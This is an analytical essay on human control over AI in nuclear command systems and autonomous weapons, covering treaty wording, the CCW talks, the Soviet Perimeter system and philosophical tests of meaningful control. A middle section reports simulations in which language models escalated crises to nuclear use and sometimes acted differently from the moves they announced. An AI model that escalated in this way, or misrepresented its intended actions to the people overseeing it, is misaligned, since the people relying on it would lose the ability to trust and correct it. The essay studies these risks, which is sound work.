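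| Russia, report to the same conference | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Only if "meaningful" requires it |

"Informing" is the most important word in these texts. Biden and Xi reserved only the choice for humans. Under their wording, an AI system could detect the missiles, judge that they were real and list the options, as long as a person chose one.

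Section 1638 concerns the fifth step. It requires people to act in carrying out a decision the president has already made. It also states that AI should not compromise the way crews validate orders. Both protections would matter if software began to launch a missile by itself, but neither would have helped in 1979 or 1983.

The 2022 joint paper goes further because it covers actions that inform the decision, although it doesn't mention AI. Its weak point is the word "critical", because nobody has said whether deleting duplicate radar tracks or summarising fifty intelligence reports on one page is critical. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. Until they do, each government can decide for itself which of its software falls under the promise.

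In 2022 the US government promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Its report to the 2026 conference uses similar wording but drops the words "all actions critical to". If software merged the sensor data, judged the attack and drafted the options, and one officer read the result aloud to the president, the officer's presence might satisfy the newer wording, because a human would be in the loop for informing the decision. It would not satisfy the older wording if any of the software's actions were critical. The change may have been accidental, and the administration presented no new policy, but other governments have only the text to go by.

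Russia's sentence has the broadest scope but the weakest requirement. A "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" could include warning and analysis, or could mean only that leaders give the final order. Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

China's white paper of November 2025 also calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility", but a person can be responsible for a decision they had little part in making. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the white paper returned to older, broader wording about "relevant weapon systems", after the statement with Biden had named nuclear weapons. She also finds Indian officials reluctant to discuss AI in nuclear forces, let alone promise anything about it. India's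 foreign secretary made the statement in the table the same month her study appeared.

Pakistan's position is stronger than it appears in the table. It has endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, a declaration from a 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, which uses the "informing and executing" wording. The United States, Britain and France have also endorsed it, but China and India have not.

In 2023, the United States included the formula in the first draft of a declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, points out the omission in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

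### The United Nations and the treaty conference

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. Its main request is for nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI in them "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

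This wording covers the information because it applies to the command systems, including those used for warning. The resolution also asks states to explain how they put the principle into practice, which most of the national statements do not explain. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and "oversight" could mean only that a person monitors a screen.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. The American and Russian promises on human control therefore remained in national reports, which those governments can rewrite on their own. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants states to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, ban AI from choosing the targets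 in nuclear war plans, and report regularly to an expert body on the AI tools they use.

The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. On the same day, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement.

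AI is used in the second step. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, helping it to analyse and interpret large streams of data. He did not say that AI judges whether an attack is under way, which is very different from sorting data on the positions of foreign submarines. But Biden and Xi's wording would permit both uses.

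Even a strict rule for nuclear systems might miss part of the problem. Shanahan points out that leaders also rely on ordinary intelligence reports and conventional military systems, and may not know that AI has shaped them. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about Russian troop movements, and the summary might leave out that the troops are on a scheduled exercise. If the summary goes into a broader assessment and then into the president's briefing, a later missile warning could seem more plausible than it should, even though no AI system has touched the nuclear command network. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

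### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

In the 1980s the Soviet Union automated part of the decision to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike. Its planners feared that an American first strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official.

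Former Soviet officers have described the system in more detail. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors would register the light, shock and radiation of any nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and the links to the General Staff were down, a small crew in a bunker could launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, according to Cortino and Murphy, but it had no sensors that transferred the authority to use them.

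The Soviet Perimeter system was a conditional delegation. Leaders decided in advance who would gain the power to launch and in what circumstances, and the machine determined whether those circumstances had arisen. The US Congress did something similar in 1815, when it let the president end shipping duties once he found that another country had ended its own. Under Perimeter, a person still made the final choice, but had only one prepared option and nobody to consult.

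There is a serious argument that Perimeter made mistakes less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning did not have to launch within minutes or risk losing the chance. He could switch on the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Perimeter required explosions on Soviet soil, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. But the crew could have received launch authority by mistake if a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications failure. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it did little to deter an attack.

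In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that America needs its own dead hand, because faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to decide, or kill the president first. They proposed an AI-based system that would respond according to decisions the president had made beforehand, so that an enemy could not hope to win by striking quickly.

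Schwartz and Horowitz reply that such a system could malfunction, that an enemy could hack it, and that nobody might understand how a machine-learning system reached its conclusion. They think it is better to make sure that enough weapons and command links survive a first strike. The American false alarms support their argument. In 1979, NORAD's computers showed an attack that no sensor had detected, so a system acting on that display would have retaliated for an attack that never happened.

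Lowther and McGiffin are right that time is short, but that does not by itself require a machine to make the decision. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The president was no longer the only person who could make the decision, but it remained a human one. The policy also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake, which is the usual objection to such delegation.

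A state might also automate its weapons to make threats more convincing. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are often hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. A machine that launches automatically removes the chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. All respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some, chosen at random, read that an automated system would carry out the threat.

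Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of parliament were 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members of parliament may have been less certain about the risk, or uneasy about an opponent they could not bargain with. The effects are modest, and the experiment simply told people that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies, probably without letting them inspect the software. But the result suggests that a state that relies on threats weakens them by promising human control, which helps explain why states make vague promises.

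### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test language models in the role of national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, each playing eight fictional countries at once. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 types of action, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The simulations began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, even from a peaceful start. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

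Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced a move and then acted. The move it actually made could differ from the one it announced. It chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

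At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. These were mostly tactical weapons, which have a limited military target, and all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This matters because a president under attack would also face a deadline.

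The 95% figure does not measure how often models would recommend nuclear weapons in ordinary disputes, because Payne designed the games as nuclear crises and gave the models nuclear options. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and the models had nothing at stake. Without people playing the same games, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

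In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams' answers. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their answers significantly. This suggests that the models reproduce some of what experts do, but not reliably enough to stand in for them.

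The simulations also had the models make the decisions, which governments say they will not allow. A model that advises a president could do harm in other ways, for example by leaving out the option to wait. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". The model could also be harmless if the president knew enough to reject poor advice. To test these possibilities, researchers would need to have people play the leaders, some with a model's advice and some without, and make the advice bad in some of the games.

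*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) still argues for using models as advisers. Robert Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, would never let AI choose targets or courses of action, but he wants planners to use it to predict how an enemy would react. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. A model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in response, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several. Peters concludes that if models can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

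Peters's condition is hard to check. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 68% of the days when they predict a 68% chance, because they make thousands of forecasts. There have been only a few nuclear crises, and Su and colleagues report a common concern that these crises provide too little data to train such systems. Nobody could rule out that the 2% estimate for Hawaii should have been 10%, yet the difference might decide whether a president attacks. A human expert's guess would be equally hard to verify, but the president could ask the expert to explain it and might be less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

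## Meaningful human control in the autonomous weapons talks

Governments can reserve a nuclear launch for a handful of leaders, but they cannot do the same with every attack in an ordinary war. An army may carry out hundreds of attacks in a day, and junior officers decide on most of them. Some weapons can now find and strike targets by themselves. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed how much that person must still decide. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols that restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The diplomats call the new weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

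### Article 36 and the elements of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty rule that requires states to check whether their new weapons are lawful. The UK government had promised that humans would always control its weapons. In an April 2013 critique of British policy, Article 36 argued that this promise meant little until ministers explained what control involved, and asked them to commit to meaningful human control over each individual attack.

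In November 2013 the group wrote a paper for diplomats who were about to take up the subject, and gave the phrase three elements:

- Information: the people who plan and carry out an attack need to know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why anyone or anything has proposed a particular object as a target.
- Action: a person must take a positive step to start the attack.
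- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

This covers more of the decision than most reservations do. A rule that a human must press the button would satisfy only the second element. Article 36 also wanted that person to know why the target had been chosen, which extends the requirement to how information is gathered and sorted.

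In 2016 the group added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. It also defended the word "meaningful", arguing that "appropriate" control would depend on the context and "effective" control on the outcome, whereas it wanted a general principle that would apply to every attack.

Campaigners soon used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". A ban in those terms needs agreed meanings of both "meaningful" and "attack". "Attack" is hard to define because the laws of war treat a bombardment with many shells as one attack.

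### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a few months before Article 36 published its first paper. The current version, dated 25 January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Semi-autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service explains, engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person picked. The law professor Aurel Sari points out in a working paper on target selection (Sari, 2026) that the directive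 defines an operator as a person. Software that picks a target for the missile therefore cannot make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon will finish its work within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Commanders must use the weapon with appropriate care and within the laws of war.

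In 2018 the US government told the other states in Geneva that it prefers "judgment" to "control" because a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without steering it or approving each shot. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of involvement differs between weapons and situations and is sometimes very small. For example, a tank's defensive system has a fraction of a second to shoot down an incoming rocket, so the crew would be killed if they had to approve the shot first.

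The main weakness of this reservation is that the department bound by it can also rewrite it. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not published one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Another Pentagon document suggests the direction of change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a new version of the joint targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop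 for critical operational decisions.

### One munition, one hour

The UN talks produced a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the UN expert group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). The phrase combines the campaigners' "control" with the Americans' "judgment", and adds "context-appropriate" for states that want the requirement to vary. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the draft's components of this control as they stood at the start of September 2026: oversight by a responsible chain of command; limits on target types and on the scale, duration, area and number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the targets or the mission; and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

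A case shows how the three standards differ. Enemy artillery has been firing from a stretch of farmland five kilometres by four. At two o'clock a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to search the area for an hour. Its software recognises self-propelled guns by their shape. It has no radio link. The only village nearby is empty, and the commander reasonably expects no civilian casualties. At 2:40 the munition recognises a gun and dives. By then some villagers are returning home, and their bus has stopped beside the gun.

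The commander complied with the American directive. She chose the weapon, place, time and purpose, and had good reason to think the attack was lawful. The munition stayed within its set area and hour, and the directive did not require anyone to look at the scene at 2:40.

Article 36's standard is stricter if each strike counts as an individual attack. The commander would have to know why the munition had selected this particular gun, and approve the strike. She would need a radio link, a camera picture and time to look at it, and would probably see the bus. But if the whole hour counts as a single attack, her launch might be the positive step that starts it, and the standard would require little more than the directive does. Campaigners use the word "individual" to rule out this reading.

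Context-appropriate judgement and control falls between the two. The commander need not approve the strike, but she must set limits that suit the circumstances, and a radio link would be the obvious way to let her call the weapon off. Shortening the mission can make it considerably safer, even if she sees no more of the target than before. If there is a 5% chance in any ten minutes that civilians will arrive near the guns, the chance is about 26% over an hour and about 10% over twenty minutes.

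This case also shows the military objection to the stricter standard. Enemies jam radio links, and if the munition needs approval but loses contact at 2:30, it will circle until its battery runs out while the guns keep firing at her soldiers. Even with a working link, she may have ten seconds to judge a grainy picture that the software has already labelled "artillery". She would then formally control the strike, and philosophers have proposed their own tests for whether such control is real.

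### The text of September 2026

Between 2024 and 2026 a group of governmental experts from the CCW's member states met for 30 days in total to formulate, by consensus, a "set of elements" for an instrument on LAWS, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets, the duration and the scope of such weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that in September 2025 delegates were still debating how to characterise the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

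The group's last session officially ended on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The delegates adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday.

Paragraph 25 of the final report defines LAWS as systems consisting of at least one weapon and "technological components operating together". Such a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and examines the adopted wording.

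Because the definition uses the word "capable", it doesn't matter what the manufacturer designed the system to do, or whether its operators usually approve each strike. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, the Chair said before the adoption that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The Chair added that "capable" also applies to the words about loss of life. On that reading, the munition in the example qualifies even if no one is at the gun it destroys.

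He also explained that, under paragraph 25, a system falls outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. It stays inside if they have only given it a class of targets to choose from. If a reconnaissance drone had found four guns in an orchard and the commander had sent the munition against those four, the munition would not have counted as a LAWS in that attack. It does count when sent to look for "self-propelled guns". The distinction resembles the American one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It depends on who picked the targets, so it would not have helped the people on the bus.

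Sari finds the paragraph less clear than it looks. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning those a weapon needs in order to work. A missile battery can fire without a weather station, for example, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. Components that merely "operate together" form a much looser group. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it, and any of several weapons may strike it. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list the parts of such a weapon in advance, and equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review because it could send data to one. The Chair said that the new words mean the same as the old ones. If Sari is right, the wider wording has an advantage, because it would cover the software between the sensor and the weapon,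 where much of the deciding happens.

Paragraph 36 concerns human involvement. Later in September, the Chair told governments that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Türkiye's delegate also used the phrase "control and human judgment" when describing the text. Only the judgment is clearly human in this phrase, so a government could argue that software may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked on 1 September for "human" to be attached to both nouns.

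### What the final version left out

The final text is weaker than the draft in several ways. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removes references to the design and development of weapons, narrows the applicable law from international law in general to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and drops ethical considerations. The final version also removes the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. IANS, summarising an investigation by the *Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. IANS also reports the deletion of a provision that would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

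That provision was the closest the draft came to barring software from choosing targets without a human check. Without it, a commander's main safeguard is the limits she sets beforehand.

The lost technical requirements matter for a similar reason. "Predictable" and "reliable" are two of the qualities that Article 36 asked for in 2016. A commander who sets a one-hour limit is relying on a prediction of what the weapon will do in that hour. The Chair said that the final report still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. That preserves part of what was lost, but it doesn't require the weapon to be reliable, since someone can understand a weapon well enough to know that it is unreliable.

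Dropping design and development puts most of the burden on whoever uses the weapon. The American directive does nearly the opposite, since its main sentence specifies what a weapon must be designed to let people do. A commander cannot add a recall function on the battlefield if the manufacturer built the munition without one.

Some governments also recorded narrow readings of the text. Türkiye stated that the text's references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. It also read part of paragraph 36 as allowing autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits a human had authorised earlier. This is close to the American view that a person can make the necessary judgments in advance.

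Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below his government's expectations. He said important paragraphs had been deleted and a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. He and Human Rights Watch still thought the report was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Before 2026, the group had never agreed on what an instrument should contain.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

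The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November, had to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. A News reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

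Supporters of a treaty had asked for a mandate to "negotiate" one, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Governments could therefore take part for two years and end with a voluntary code. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity.

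By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

Willing states could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most of the countries with the largest arsenals never joined those treaties, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the states most likely to build them in large numbers. It might still make such weapons disreputable, roughly as the mine treaty did with mines for two decades. Russia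 told the preparatory meeting in September that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain also wants to keep the work in the CCW.

### The case for new rules, and the case against

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC (2026) wrote that paragraph 25 of the July draft gave a "workable and principled definition" and warned states not to weaken it. The ICRC would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and artillery. A farmhouse can become a lawful target if an enemy commander moves in, but a machine would have to recognise how somebody is using it, which is harder than recognising a gun. The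 same reasoning supports the ban on targeting people, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target and may look much like one who is still fighting.

These rules would permit the munition in the example, since it targets only guns. The people on the bus would still be in danger, so the ICRC's limits on time, area and circumstances of use would also have to apply.

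Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, has similar demands. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine the law.

The United States replies that the law already covers these weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. If a self-guiding weapon hits an enemy gun more accurately than an artillery barrage would, a special rule about control might lead to more civilian deaths. That is a serious argument, and the law does apply. But these duties fall on people, who can fulfil them only if they can foresee what the weapon will do. Because the American delegation relied on existing law, it had good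 reason to keep the requirement that weapons be predictable, but according to the *Washington Post* it helped to delete that requirement.

Russia objects to the terms themselves because international law does not clearly define them. At the September meeting its delegate accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. He also saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

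The objection about definitions is partly right. In the munition example, "meaningful human control" can require a person to approve the strike at 2:40 or only to have launched the weapon at 2:00, depending on what counts as an attack. A government accused of breaking such a rule could choose the interpretation that suited it. But the laws of war already depend on imprecise words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm to civilians, and military lawyers have worked out what they mean by applying them to cases. Judges in Germany did the same with "essential" decisions. The Russian alternative is also less precise than the phrase it would replace, because it lets each state choose its own form of control and so excludes almost nothing.

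The 2026 draft partly met the objection with rules that do not need a theory of control. An inspector can check whether a munition has a time limit, whether it stays inside its area and whether someone can switch it off. Some observers wanted more, and Reaching Critical Will records calls in early 2026 to strengthen the concept so that human judgement and control must always be retained. But the final version's requirements on technology will matter as much as the adjective it uses to describe human control, because limits on an unpredictable weapon are unreliable.

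### Anthropic and the Pentagon

During the talks, the AI company Anthropic tried to set a limit of this kind itself. In July 2025 the US defence department gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions.

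Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. But he objected that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable.

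Amodei based this reservation on the technology's shortcomings, so it would weaken as models improved. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people does not depend in the same way on how well the weapons work.

The department said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but its spokesman objected that a supplier should not dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The objection is reasonable on grounds of democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. However, the only rule the department could offer in place of Anthropic's was its own directive, which permits autonomous weapons after a review and which the department can change.

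On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. The company was therefore shut out of defence contracts while the case continued, although other agencies could keep using Claude. Both courts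 considered only how the government may respond when a supplier tries to reserve a military decision for humans, not whether a supplier may do so.

Anthropic's exception was also narrower than the publicity suggested. According to IANS, the *Washington Post* found that the US military had used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Amodei's definition does not cover software that recommends targets if a person approves each strike.

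OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may not use its models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change of policy would not loosen it. But Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and the US government has spent years explaining to other states that this is different from human control.

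## Philosophical tests of whether control is real

A commander who has ten seconds to judge a grainy picture formally controls the strike, but many people would doubt that her control is real. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define the difference between formal and real control. They drew on an older debate about when people are responsible for their own actions, and they wrote their answer as design requirements because engineers can still change a system before anyone uses it.

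### Control over one's own actions

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described the kind of control that makes someone morally responsible for an action. In their view, a person can be responsible for an action that has a complete causal explanation, but the process that leads to the action must meet two conditions.

The process has to respond to reasons. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. The process also has to be the person's own. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but someone else implanted those reasons. People make a process their own partly by accepting that others may hold them responsible for its results. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome.

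Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to actions that people carry out through machines. When a commander sends out a weapon, its software becomes part of the process that leads from her reasons to the result. They call the extended conditions tracking and tracing. A system that fails either one is not under meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would be different when the relevant reasons were different. "System" here means the machine together with the people who operate it. For a strike on a house, tracking requires that:

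1. if there were children in the house, the system would not strike it;
2. if there were no children and nothing else counted against the strike, the system would strike it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. A run of correct results does not prove tracking. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, apparently without mistakes. Most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

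Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets the condition, because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

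Neither condition guarantees that people use a system well. A commander may know that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and still use it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count that weapon as under her control, which is why a court could convict her.

### A mine, a missile and a list of targets

An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, whether a soldier, a farmer or a child, even after the war has ended. It fails tracking because it does not respond to anyone's reasons for sparing them. It can pass tracing, since the officer who ordered the minefield knows what mines do and that people will hold her responsible, but she never decided on any particular victim. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thinks part of what is wrong with mines is that no one takes responsibility for the decision about who is killed. A fence that keeps farmers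 away would improve tracking without changing the mine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such changes to the surroundings, and suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

Suppose the operator of a guided missile watches the target through a camera in the missile's nose and steers it until impact. A child runs into view, and she steers the missile into an empty field. The missile cannot recognise children, but the missile and its operator together respond to the child. She is trained to understand the weapon and knows she will have to answer for the result. The arrangement meets both conditions as long as the picture is clear and she has time to react.

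The third case is an officer who approves targets that software recommends. For each person on the list he sees a name, a location and a score, but not the phone records and drone footage behind it, and nobody has told him how often the software is wrong. The software picked one of them, a taxi driver, because fighters often call him for a ride. The officer would have approved the strike whether the man was a driver or a fighter. He does not understand the software's limits, and the developers who do feel no responsibility for the strikes. This arrangement fails both conditions, although a human authorises every attack. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes more generally that a person who cannot assess a recommendation may lack the knowledge to judge when to intervene.

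A system can also track reasons with nobody in the loop. A tank's automatic defence against rockets does what the crew have reason to want if it reliably fires only at rockets and the crew switch it off when their own infantry are walking beside the tank. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that a person must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also reject the claim that commanders keep control simply by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. A procedure can require a general to judge how easily an enemy could hack a weapon, or whether her staff could switch it off in time, even if she is unable to judge these things.

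### Causing, answering for and stopping a strike

The officer's approval is a cause of every strike, because no strike happens without it. But causing a strike is not enough to control it, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on also causes whatever the button does.

A person can also be responsible for something without controlling it. Some laws make people pay for damage they could not have prevented, although a criminal conviction usually requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act differently. A drunk driver may have lost control of the car by the time he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. The army could declare the officer responsible for every strike on the list, which would make clear whom to punish but give him no more control.

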